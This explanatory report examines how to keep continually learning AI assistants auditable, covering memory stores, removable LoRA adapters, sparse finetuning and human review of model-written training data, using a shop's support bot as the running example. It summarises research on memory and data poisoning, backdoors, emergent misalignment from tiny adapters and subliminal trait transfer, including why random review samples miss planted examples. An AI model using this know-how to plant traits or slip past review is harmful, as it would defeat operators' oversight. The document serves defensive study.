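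### What a reader of the memory can miss

Readable memory helps only if someone has time to read it. If the assistant writes one 40-word entry from every 100 conversations, it produces 500 entries a week, or 20,000 words, which a manager can read in about 80 minutes. If it writes one entry for every conversation, for instance to remember each customer's preferences, it produces 2 million words a week, which would take about 133 hours to read. A manager could realistically audit the first store in full, but the shop would have to rely on samples or another model to check the second.

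A reviewer who reads entries one at a time also misses their combined effects. Suppose one entry has the assistant refund the delivery fee for late parcels, and another has it accept a customer's word on when a parcel arrived. A manager could reasonably approve each entry, but together they give free delivery to anyone who says a parcel was late. A week's 500 entries form 124,750 pairs, not counting pairs with older entries or larger combinations.

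Storing what the system learns in memory makes poisoning easier in one respect. In training, a planted example is diluted by 50,000 real conversations, but a planted memory entry reaches the model undiluted every time the software retrieves it. An entry in a file that loads on every turn reaches every customer's conversation. A false statement that the shop has stopped checking receipts for headphones reads like any other policy, and the only way to catch it is to compare it with the actual policy. ESCROW's links from skills to policy clauses would help, because a false rule would have no clause to link to. The model can also write bad entries without an attacker, as it did in the 27 jailbreak-like summaries that OpenAI found.

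Storing memory as text makes it easier to recover from a false entry once someone notices it. The shop can search for the entry, delete it and, if the software logs which entries it loads, list the customers who received wrong answers. But if the assistant has already used the entry to write others, deleting the original leaves those in place.

An entry affects an answer only if the system retrieves it, and retrieval is often much harder to read than the entries. In a vector store, a neural network turns each entry into a long list of numbers, and the software fetches the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the customer's question. A manager may still be able to read the entry as plain text, but can't tell from it which questions will retrieve it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes "functional forgetting", in which an old entry remains in the store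 but newer ones outrank it, so the model never sees it. The survey also covers memories made of a model's internal activations, which people can hardly inspect and which work only with the model that produced them. At LinkedIn, a polluted vector index once needed hours of rebuilding. Wang and colleagues report that redirecting queries to a safe set of content cut recovery to minutes.

Finally, a model may not use an entry as a human reader would expect. When BMO's agent worked directly from policies written for human auditors, it passed only 21.0% of the test cases, even with three attempts at each. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes giving two models an irrelevant note about apples. Claude ignored it, while Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, always brought it up. Moving memories between models, as Letta promises users can do, is therefore risky. If the shop replaces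 its base model and keeps the memory, a diff of the memory will show no changes, but the assistant may apply the same entries differently, and test results from the old model will no longer hold.

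## Confining weight changes to adapters that can be removed

Some lessons are too large or subtle to write down as text, so a system can learn them only by training weights. The operator can leave the tested weights unchanged by training an adapter alongside them and storing it in a separate file. An adapter is much harder to read than a memory entry but just as easy to remove.

### How low-rank adaptation works

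Most adapters for language models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, $x$, and multiplies it by a grid of weights, $W$. Full fine-tuning can change every number in $W$. LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and adds a correction made from two much smaller grids, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer's output becomes

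$$h = (W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax).$$

Suppose the layer takes in 4,096 numbers and puts out 4,096, and the adapter has rank 8. Then $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and multiplying by it squeezes the input into 8 numbers. $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and it expands those 8 numbers into 4,096, which the layer adds to its usual output. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together contain

$$8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$$

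numbers. $W$ contains $4{,}096^2$, or about 16.8 million, so the adapter trains 0.39% as many. At the start of training, every number in $B$ is zero. The correction is therefore zero too, and the model behaves exactly like the base model until training moves it away.

The rank limits the corrections the adapter can make, because everything it adds to the layer's output is a mixture of the 8 columns of $B$. Raising the rank loosens this limit. Hu and colleagues note that adapters on every layer, with a high enough rank, can express roughly what full fine-tuning can.

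### What removing an adapter restores

If the software computes $Wx$ and $BAx$ separately, removing the adapter means leaving out $BAx$. The file containing $W$ has not changed since the tests. An outsider can confirm this by comparing the file's checksum, a short value computed from its contents, with the one the testers recorded. If they match, the weights in use are the tested ones, and the old test results apply again.

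Operators often merge an adapter instead, computing $W + BA$ once and storing the result as the new weights. This makes the model as fast as it was without the adapter. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting $BA$ recovers $W$. This is true in exact arithmetic, but computers store weights to only a few significant digits. With three digits, a weight of 0.0123 plus a correction of 0.456 comes to 0.4683, which the computer stores as 0.468. Subtracting 0.456 then gives 0.0120. Such errors are usually harmless, but the checksum no longer matches, so nobody can show that the tested model is back. An operator who discards $BA$ after merging has nothing to subtract. Keeping an untouched copy of $W$ avoids both problems.

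Training new adapters on top of old ones causes a more serious problem. If the shop's second weekly adapter starts from $W + B_1A_1$, it learns to correct whatever the first one left wrong. Removing only the first then leaves $W + B_2A_2$, a model that nobody trained or tested. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a system that trains adapter layers in sequence on successive slices of data, so each layer depends on its own slice and all earlier ones. Deleting data from one slice means switching off that slice's layer and every later one. If the shop stacked its adapters this way for a year and then deleted a conversation from week 3, it would lose everything learned from week 3 to week 52 unless it retrained those adapters.

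Training every adapter directly on the original $W$ avoids that dependence between weights. Week 3's adapter still has some influence on week 4's, because the conversations from week 4 contain answers the assistant gave with week 3's adapter switched on.

### Sharing one adapter or keeping several

The simplest design uses one adapter for everything, so the shop has only one version to test each week. But all the training then changes the same small set of weights, so later lessons can overwrite earlier ones. In *CaLLM*, Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026) trained Google's 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 model on eight very different tasks in turn, including code completion, science questions and arithmetic. With one shared adapter, its average score at the end was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 before training. On the first task, classifying the stance of Chinese texts, accuracy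 was 0.62 before training and 0.03 at the end. Switching the adapter off would restore the 0.62 but remove everything the model had learned from all eight tasks.

At the other extreme, each customer could have a separate adapter. Adapters need little storage. Hu and colleagues report that an adapter for GPT-3, a 350-gigabyte model, takes up about 35 megabytes, so storing the model with 100 adapters takes 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. A customer who feeds the system poisoned data would damage only their own adapter, and the shop could honour a deletion request by deleting one file. But a shop with 100,000 customers would have 100,000 versions to test, and most customers say too little in a year to train a useful adapter.

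Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, trained a separate adapter for each data source. They used web pages from 21 sites and four base models, each with about 7 billion weights. For each query, a router excludes the adapters that the user has no permission to use, then picks the best fit among the rest by comparing the query with samples from each source. In their hospital example, a finance officer can ask what a cardiac visit costs without access to the adapter trained on patient records.

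Fleshman and Van Durme gave the models the first half of a page and measured how well they predicted the second half. The measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely words to choose from at each step, so lower is better and 1 would be perfect.

| Base model | User may use the right adapter | User may not | Right adapter before deletion | Same adapter retrained without the pages |
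| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 | 1.4 | 15.4 |

Both access control and deletion worked, and retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less computation than retraining on the whole collection. The guarantee covers only what the adapters learned, and the same page may have been in the base model's original training data. The router also needs rebuilding because it was fitted to samples from each source.

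The router picked the right adapter for 69% to 81% of queries, depending on the base model. Its mistakes made answers worse but couldn't give access to a forbidden adapter, because the software applies the permissions separately. If the shop used this design with separate adapters for returns, deliveries and warranties, a log of the router's choices would help it trace errors. After a false promise about a warranty, investigators could see which adapter was active and start with the conversations it was trained on.

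### A pool with a fixed number of places

One adapter per source means that the number of adapters grows with the number of sources. CaLLM caps it. For each batch of prompts, the software averages the base model's internal numbers into one vector, $e$, and compares this with a stored vector, $p_i$, that summarises the data behind adapter $i$. The distance is

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{e \cdot p_i}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert p_i \rVert},$$

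which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way. The software then follows one of three rules:

- If the nearest adapter is within a set distance, train it further and move its stored vector halfway towards the new batch.
- If none is that close and the pool has a free place, create a new adapter.
- If none is that close and the pool is full, overwrite the adapter with the lowest usage count.

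With eight places for the eight tasks, the average score was 0.41 according to the paper's results table, though its text gives 0.44. Scores on earlier tasks barely changed after later training, rising by 0.01 on average, whereas they fell by 0.21 with the single shared adapter. With six places, two arithmetic tasks shared an adapter and interfered little with each other. With four, unrelated tasks shared adapters and the loss reached 0.19.

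The order of the data also matters. When Celik and colleagues mixed small chunks from all eight tasks, four places for adapters gave a slightly better running average than eight (0.42 against 0.39). This was apparently because alternating between related tasks kept refreshing each one. Customers' conversations arrive mixed like this, so the shop couldn't assume that more adapters are better.

Separate adapters prevent tasks from overwriting each other, but they don't guarantee that training helps. CaLLM still scored 0.43 on the Chinese stance task, compared with 0.62 for the untrained model. On a second benchmark of 19 dialogue tasks, no training method beat the untrained model. A support assistant's work looks more like these dialogue tasks, so the shop should check that it needs an adapter before building a pool of them.

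CaLLM's conference abstract, *Route, Reuse, Repurpose*, calls the overwriting of old adapters a "bounded-cost form of intentional knowledge removal". The removal doesn't seem fully intentional, because a usage counter picks which adapter to overwrite. At the shop, the least-used adapter might be the one for product recalls, which are rare but important. Celik and colleagues accept that a rare adapter could be lost, but say that grouping similar tasks prevented this in practice. The shop could also save a copy of an adapter before overwriting it. If it overwrites an adapter because it must delete the data, it should reset the adapter's weights to their starting values, since further training alone may leave traces of what was there.

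The saved copy should also include the router's stored vectors, because restoring the adapters alone would not restore the system's earlier behavior. The vectors change whenever CaLLM reuses an adapter, so a question that went to one adapter in March may go to another in April even if neither adapter has changed.

### Changing a few places inside the network

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) confined changes to a small part of the model itself. They used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a table of a million slots replaces part of one layer. Each slot holds 1,024 trained numbers, and the model looks up only a few slots for each token. Although the table is called a memory, it is made of weights, so nobody can read it like a file of notes.

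To learn from a new batch, the method counts how often the batch uses each slot. It then gives slot $i$ the score

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1},$$

where $c(i)$ is the number of times the new batch uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and $n_i$ is how many of those batches use the slot. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 general batches. A slot that all of them use scores $\log(1001/1001) = 0$ and is normally left alone, because the model probably needs it for grammar or common knowledge. Only the highest-scoring slots, 500 in the main experiment, then receive training.

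The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and tested it on a separate set of questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates, which taught it at least as many of the new facts as the other two methods. The LoRA result shows that freezing the base weights $W$ does little to guarantee that the combined model keeps its earlier performance while an adapter is switched on.

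Sparse updates also produce an exact list of the slots that changed. The operator could save the old contents of those slots and restore them later. For 500 slots, that means storing 512,000 numbers, or about a megabyte at two bytes each. But training on later facts may change some of the same slots, and undoing an early lesson would then disturb later ones, as it does with stacked adapters.

The evidence is still narrow because the model was small, the tasks were factual, and the tests for forgetting covered knowledge, common sense and maths but not refusals. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieving documents is the natural solution for facts today, and hope their method will extend to skills such as coding. The method also needs a model with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models trained without them and again finds little forgetting,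 though the balance between learning and retention depends on the task.

### A small adapter can make a large change

Training 0.39% as many numbers can still produce a large change in behaviour, because the number of trained weights limits the variety of a change but is a poor guide to its size. In a rank-1 adapter, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, so the layer adds $(a \cdot x)\,b$ to its output. This addition always lies along $b$, but training can make it arbitrarily large. If whether the model refuses depends on how later layers respond to that direction, a large addition along it may be enough to change whether the model refuses.

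Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, fixed almost everything about an adapter in advance and trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of school maths problems from 76% to 91%. A second set of results in the paper, from a different set-up, puts the starting score at 88.2%, so the gain may partly reflect how the model presents its answers. In the second set, though, training 13 numbers also raised the model's score on harder competition problems from 30.0% to 54.5%.

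These gains required reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. Training 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83% on the school problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward carries little information but almost all of it is relevant, so very few numbers can store it. If the shop trained its assistant on customers' ratings, it would be using reinforcement learning, and a tiny adapter might be enough to teach the assistant to please customers.

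Safety behaviour seems especially easy to change. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), a rank-1 adapter was enough to give a 14-billion-weight reasoning model the best combination of safety and reasoning of any rank tested. The paper suggests that one internal direction often governs refusals. Training could use that direction to repair a model's safety behaviour or to damage it.

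Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that very low-rank adapters can also produce the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B, trained on risky financial advice. The misaligned model seemed to recover after about 40 examples of good advice and then to resist further bad training, but much of this disappeared once they made the good and bad answers similar in length. The misalignment mainly affected answers to innocent questions, so it barely showed on a standard test of harmful requests, and a shop that tested only refusals could have approved the adapter.

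In one set of experiments, smaller adapters did more damage. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment experiments and asked it questions unrelated to code.

| What they trained | Coherent but misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 7.4% |
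| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% |
| All weights | 0.3% |

Their explanation is that a model with many trainable parameters can learn the narrow task separately. A small adapter has too few parameters to do this, so training instead strengthens a malicious character that the base model can already express.

The pattern isn't general. Each adapter figure comes from a single training run, and one of five repeated runs at rank 32 showed no effect. The smaller Qwen2.5 models stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. When Drake and Eberstadt used openly bad medical advice instead of insecure code, training all the weights of the 32B model produced about 22% misaligned answers. Cao and colleagues' results also conflict with this pattern, since adapters weakened Llama's refusals less than full fine-tuning did. So low rank isn't reliably worse, but it can't serve as the limit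 $B$ in the definition of bounded learning. A useful limit has to measure how much the model's outputs have changed.

### Adapters that pass alone and fail together

An operator with several good adapters may want to use them at once. Suppose the assistant refuses a harmful request whenever some internal signal is above 1, and the base model's signal is 1.5. The returns adapter and the delivery adapter each lower it by 0.3. Either one alone leaves the signal at 1.2, so each passes every refusal test. Together they bring it down to 0.9, and the assistant complies. Real networks are harder to predict than this, because later layers don't simply add the two effects.

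Combining adapters can make a model much worse. In *AdapterSwap*, Gemma's perplexity was 3.1 with the router's first choice of adapter, 588 with an average of its first two choices, and 1,456 with an average of three. The other base models also got worse, but by much less. *LoRI* (2025) reports that directly merging adapters for language, maths, code and safety substantially reduced performance on code and safety. A variant that restricts which numbers each adapter may change reduced the interference.

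In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four public adapters to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's maths score fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and its coding score fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. Some of the adapters reduced performance on their own, so combining them did not cause all of the loss. Halving every adapter's contribution brought the maths score back to 70.5% but the coding score only to 56.1%.

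Before merging anything, the team checked whether each adapter was made for the base model being used and whether it changed the weights by more than a negligible amount. Only 7.5% of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed, and most of the others failed because they were trained on a different base model. Such an adapter can load without an error message, but in a controlled comparison, including one made for Llama 3 in the Llama 3.1 merge raised the maths loss from 9.2 to 21.7 points. The shop therefore has to retrain its adapters if it moves to a new base model, even if the old ones still appear to work. Aharon and colleagues point out that the two checks also don't detect backdoors.

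Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten adapters form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the number of combinations of two or more is

$$2^{10} - 10 - 1 = 1{,}013.$$

Testing these combinations at an hour each would take 42 days, but the shop has only a week between updates. That count assumes each adapter is fully on or fully off. If adapters can run at different strengths, the number of combinations is unlimited. The number of combinations also complicates removal. If the shop runs all ten adapters together and removes one, the remaining nine may be a combination it has never tested. Only removing all ten is sure to restore the tested base model.

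A router that activates one adapter at a time, as CaLLM's does, reduces the list of versions to test to ten plus the base model. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) instead blends up to 20 adapters, weighting each by its relevance to the input. It found no sign that destructive interference was a dominant problem, probably because irrelevant adapters get weights close to zero. But the blend changes with each input, so a tester has no fixed list of versions to work through.

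### What investigators can trace and read

Investigators can use an adapter's records to find the data it was trained on, but that data may still include 50,000 conversations. Examining the adapter itself does little to narrow them down, because nobody can tell from the 65,536 numbers in one layer what the assistant has learned about refunds.

Very small adapters are somewhat easier to study. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trains a rank-1 adapter on seven weight grids in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B. Each grid's part of the adapter produces a single number for each token, $a \cdot x$, and researchers can look for the kinds of text that make it large. This shows when part of an adapter is active, but a manager would learn far more from a written rule. Rank 1 also produced the most misaligned answers in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, so the adapters that are easiest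 to inspect are not necessarily the safest.

Adapters make changes reversible and somewhat easier to trace, as long as the operator keeps the base model, the adapters and any router settings. They don't limit how much behaviour can change while they are switched on. They also don't let anyone read what the system has learned, so the operator has to examine the data used to train them.

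## Reviewing model-generated training data before an update uses it

Some of the data that trains an adapter comes straight from customers. Raw conversations are often poor training material, though, so some systems first have a model turn experience into cleaner examples. The reviewer then checks text that a model wrote to train itself.

### How a model writes its own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that learns to write its own training data. They gave Qwen2.5-7B short factual passages and asked it to list what followed from each one. They call such a list a self-edit. From the shop's returns policy, the assistant might write that a customer who received a kettle on 1 March can return it until 30 April. Training repeats four steps:

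1. The model reads a passage and writes five alternative self-edits.
2. Software trains a separate adapter on each one.
3. Each adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Software picks the self-edit that raised the score most and fine-tunes the model to write more like it.

After two rounds of 50 passages each, the model wrote better lessons than at the start. The table shows its accuracy on questions about new passages, which it learned either one at a time or 200 together.

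| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own self-edits, before SEAL's training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Self-edits after SEAL's training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

In a second experiment, a small Llama model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, for instance by rotating the examples or changing the learning rate. Its choices led to correct answers in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), up from 8 of 40 (20%) before it had learned to make them. The team had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings.

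SEAL's reward depends only on questions about the new passage. A false statement in a self-edit doesn't lower the reward if no question covers it, and neither does damage to older knowledge. When the team applied self-edits one after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could also write its own test questions where none exist. This would let the shop's assistant learn from ordinary conversations, but if it misread a conversation, the same mistake could end up in both the self-edit and the test questions.

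*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines self-edits more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself. In principle, that includes code that gathers new data or rewrites the software around the model. SEAL's self-edits contain only training data and training settings, which makes them much easier for a person to review, because a shop manager can check a sentence about kettles but probably not a program.

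### Where a person can step in

Suppose again that staff overrule the assistant about a late kettle return, and that a model turns the conversation into training data. A reviewer could intervene at four points.

| What the reviewer sees | In the kettle case | What the reviewer can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw experience | The conversation and the staff correction | A wrong conclusion that the model later draws from it |
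| Generated examples | Twenty invented return requests with answers | Patterns spread over many examples |
| A proposed rule | "Accept returns within 60 days of delivery" | Lessons that don't fit into a sentence |
| Behaviour after training | The updated assistant's answers about returns | Behaviour that the questions don't bring out |

Rules are the quickest to review because one rule can replace hundreds of examples. *AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud framework built around approving rules, first applied to invoice processing. An expert who spots a mistake describes the correction in ordinary language, and a model helps turn it into a rule with conditions and an action. Software checks that the rule is well formed and shows how it would affect other cases before the expert approves or rejects it. Permanent changes to the central rulebook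 or the agent's own logic need approval from several people, so that nobody can disguise a major policy change as a small correction.

Agent Gym applies approved rules to the agent's output without changing the agent. Fixed comparisons decide when a rule applies, so the same case always triggers the same rules, and Agent Gym keeps both the original output and the corrected one. The expert can predict most of what a rule will do, except where the rule's action uses a model to work out the new values. The effects of training examples are much harder to predict, and a reviewer can approve every example and still not know what the model will learn.

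Some lessons can't be written as rules, though. The shop could write down its return period, but it would struggle to write down how an experienced employee calms an angry customer. It would need examples to teach that, and someone would have to review them.

### How many examples a person can check

Reading a week's 50,000 conversations at 30 seconds each would take about 417 hours, which is full-time work for more than ten people. If a model wrote five training examples from each conversation, the shop would need about 52 full-time reviewers to read them all at the same pace.

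A random sample is much cheaper, since 300 examples take two and a half hours. But suppose the reviewer finds no fault in any of them. If a share $p$ of all the examples is bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

The reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the examples are bad. A batch of 50,000 could still contain up to about 500 bad examples.

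Fewer than 500 may be enough for an attack. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could give a language model a backdoor, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. The main experiments concerned pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text, and the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so 250 isn't a threshold for the shop's weekly fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues cite earlier findings that as few as ten can be enough in fine-tuning.

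A random sample of 300 conversations has a 78% chance of including at least one planted example if there are 250 of them, but only a 6% chance if there are ten. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten in the sample, the reviewer would have to read about 13,000 conversations, which takes 108 hours. The reviewer would also have to recognise the planted example, and attackers can make such examples look innocent.

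The shop could do better by using software to pick out the 1,000 riskiest conversations to read, such as those with refunds outside the policy, new accounts, or text that addresses the assistant's training. Reading them would take about eight hours. The shop would still need to read a random sample of the rest, because an attacker who knows the selection rules will avoid triggering them.

### Reviewers who get used to approving

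These calculations assume that the reviewer never misses a visible fault, but people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading text is a different task, but if the shop's reviewer also missed 30% of bad examples, a clean sample of 300 would be consistent with up to about 710 bad examples in the batch, instead of 500.

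People who see frequent warnings can also learn to click past them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, which is partly how such a habit forms.

Agent Gym limits false alarms by having a model check each suspected rulebook violation three times and report it only if all three checks confirm it. But this also misses more real violations than a single check would. If each check independently catches 90% of them, all three confirm only about 73%.

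An easy way to measure how many faults a reviewer misses is to hide known bad examples in the data under review. If the shop adds 15 to the 300 and the reviewer catches 12, the detection rate is roughly 80%, and the shop can use that rate to correct its estimate of how many of the original 300 are bad. The added examples also keep the reviewer attentive, because faults turn up more often.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

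An attentive reviewer can still miss a problem that no single example contains. In *Subliminal Learning*, published in 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then used 10,000 of the remaining replies to fine-tune a copy of the model that had never received the owl instruction. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

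Cloud and colleagues found that more serious traits can also pass from the model that writes the data (the teacher) to the model that trains on it (the student). They used a teacher trained on insecure code, like the misaligned models of Betley and colleagues, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the lists of numbers it wrote. The students still became misaligned. Traits also passed through computer code and step-by-step maths solutions. The team asked language models to find the trait in the data, but they couldn't do so reliably.

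The trait shows up in how often the teacher makes each choice. Suppose a neutral model writes the digit 7 in 10% of places and the owl-loving model writes it in 11%. A reviewer can't tell which model wrote a single 7. But 100,000 digits from the owl-loving model will contain about 11,000 sevens instead of 10,000, and that difference is more than ten times the variation that chance would normally produce. Training picks up such differences, which in real data are spread over many digits and contexts.

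Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured this for individual replies. For a reply $r$, they calculated

$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{biased instruction}) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral instruction}),$$

using an average over several neutral instructions for the second term. $G$ is positive when the biased instruction makes the reply more likely. Among a biased teacher's own replies, its average can't be negative, but individual values go both ways. The correlation between one reply's $G$ and the immediate effect of training on it was only 0.05 to 0.27. When the team sorted replies into ten groups by $G$ and trained a model on each, the correlation with the accumulated change after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. So even software that scores every reply says little about any one of them, although it can rank large groups fairly well.

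A reviewer who reads examples one by one can also overlook what is missing. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how repeated training on a model's own output makes common patterns more common and rare ones disappear. Every example in the shop's sample might be fine even though questions about product recalls have dropped out of the data. Counting the examples on each topic would reveal this, and keeping real conversations in each round of training helps prevent it.

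### Why the teacher and student must be related

Subliminal learning mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. When Cloud and colleagues paired unrelated models, the teacher's trait generally did not transfer. They also proved that if the two share a starting point, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output, whatever its content, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them.

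Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how this works inside the model. Telling a model to love an animal has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to its internal numbers. The vector makes the model more likely to name that animal and slightly changes which digits it picks. A student that learns to imitate those digits acquires a similar vector, and with it the preference. When the team removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists of digits, almost all of the effect on students disappeared. A different base model represents animals and digits differently, so the same digits don't push it towards the same animal.

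The shop's assistant trains on answers from its own earlier versions, which share its base model. Suppose the version from week 10 is too eager to please. The shop notices in week 12, removes the adapter and deletes every conversation with an improper refund. A new adapter trained on the remaining answers from weeks 10 and 11 could still pick up the eagerness, even though those answers are about couriers and kettle filters.

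### How robust the effect is

Several 2026 studies tested when subliminal learning happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of the student's adapter. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 20.8% with a rank-8 adapter and to 50.4% with rank 32, but only to 22.0% with rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely depended on using the same standing instructions in training and testing. At rank 32, removing them during testing cut the wolf rate from 50.4% to 12.9%.

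Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is too fragile to be a dependable way to pass on traits. Blank and colleagues also found that traits transferred only with low-rank training. But these findings give the shop little reassurance, because it would probably train small adapters and use the same standing instructions every week. The most consistent transfer in the original experiments came through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose.

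*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in eight tasks besides number lists, though unevenly. When the teacher wrote news summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

The amount of data also matters. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, compared students that saw only the teacher's chosen tokens with students that saw its full list of probabilities for each next token. Students given the probabilities recovered the teacher's steering vector almost exactly from a few hundred examples. Students given ordinary text recovered it much less accurately, even after tens of thousands of examples, because each chosen token is partly random and training amplifies the resulting noise. A small batch of text is therefore safer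 in this respect, but a batch of 50,000 conversations is not small. An operator that trains on full probabilities to reduce the amount of data it needs gives up most of this protection.

### Changing the source of the data

If the problem comes from a shared base model, the shop could have an unrelated model write the training examples, though the updated model might then learn less well. In SEAL's experiments, a model trained on GPT-4.1's text instead of its own self-edits scored 0.7 percentage points lower when it learned one passage and 4.4 points lower when it learned 200.

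Generating the data with an unrelated model is a good but incomplete remedy. Liu and colleagues also found much weaker transfer between different models, but they cite one study in which traits crossed between model families through filtered records of agents' work, and another in which transfer within one model persisted after the text was rewritten. Models with different product names may also be related. In the original experiments, traits passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently share a starting point, and an outside buyer usually can't check whether two models do. An unrelated model can also pass on its own faults through the visible content of its examples.

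### Letting software choose the examples

Automated screening can cover all 50,000 examples, but it needs a measure of what makes an example harmful. Bach and colleagues use the size of the gradient. In their four-stage runs on Qwen3-4B, 16.6% of answers were unsafe after ordinary training and 11.8% after training on randomly selected examples. Keeping the 20% of examples nearest the middle of the gradient range lowered the rate to 6.0%. Keeping the 20% with the smallest gradients lowered it to 3.0%, but the average task score fell from 58.1 to 56.3.

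For the shop, keeping a fifth means discarding 40,000 conversations a week. These may include the most useful ones, because a staff correction that contradicts the assistant's usual answer is likely to have a large gradient. The method can reduce accidental damage to refusals, but it isn't designed to detect attackers or hidden traits.

Choosing which examples to train on can even create a trait. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on numbers from an ordinary random number generator rather than a teacher model. They estimated how strongly each number would push the model towards naming the elephant as its favourite animal, then removed the 27% that pushed hardest in the opposite direction. The elephant's share of answers rose from 17% to 80%, whereas removing numbers at random had almost no effect. Whoever controls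 the filter can therefore steer the model without writing any training data. The shop should record what its filter removes, since a reviewer who sees only the remaining data would find nothing odd.

Long and Paulo's scores are a form of data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to a behaviour. The researchers had to know which behaviour they were looking for to calculate the scores. They also got much better results from a model that had already trained on the numbers. Scores from the model before that training raised the elephant's share to only about 25–28%. Attribution is therefore more useful for tracing a known problem than for finding an unknown one before training.

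Software can also judge an example by how training on it changes a model. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, added such a check to SEAL. After each self-edit, the software can measure the model's drop in accuracy on questions from earlier edits. If the drop exceeds a set limit, the software shrinks the adapter's weights until the drop is acceptable, or rejects the self-edit. This catches forgetting that no reader could detect from the text. But training and testing a model on one self-edit took SEAL 30 to 45 seconds, about as long as a person needs to read an example. The shop could run many such checks at once, though it would probably check batches instead.

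### Showing reviewers what the data teaches

Most defences against subliminal learning need someone to name the trait first. Liu and colleagues measure how far a student model moves towards a known trait during training and penalise it for leaving a narrow range. This cut the share of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss on the main task. The method would help a shop that already worries about its assistant learning flattery, but it would not help if the assistant had picked up a trait nobody thought to measure.

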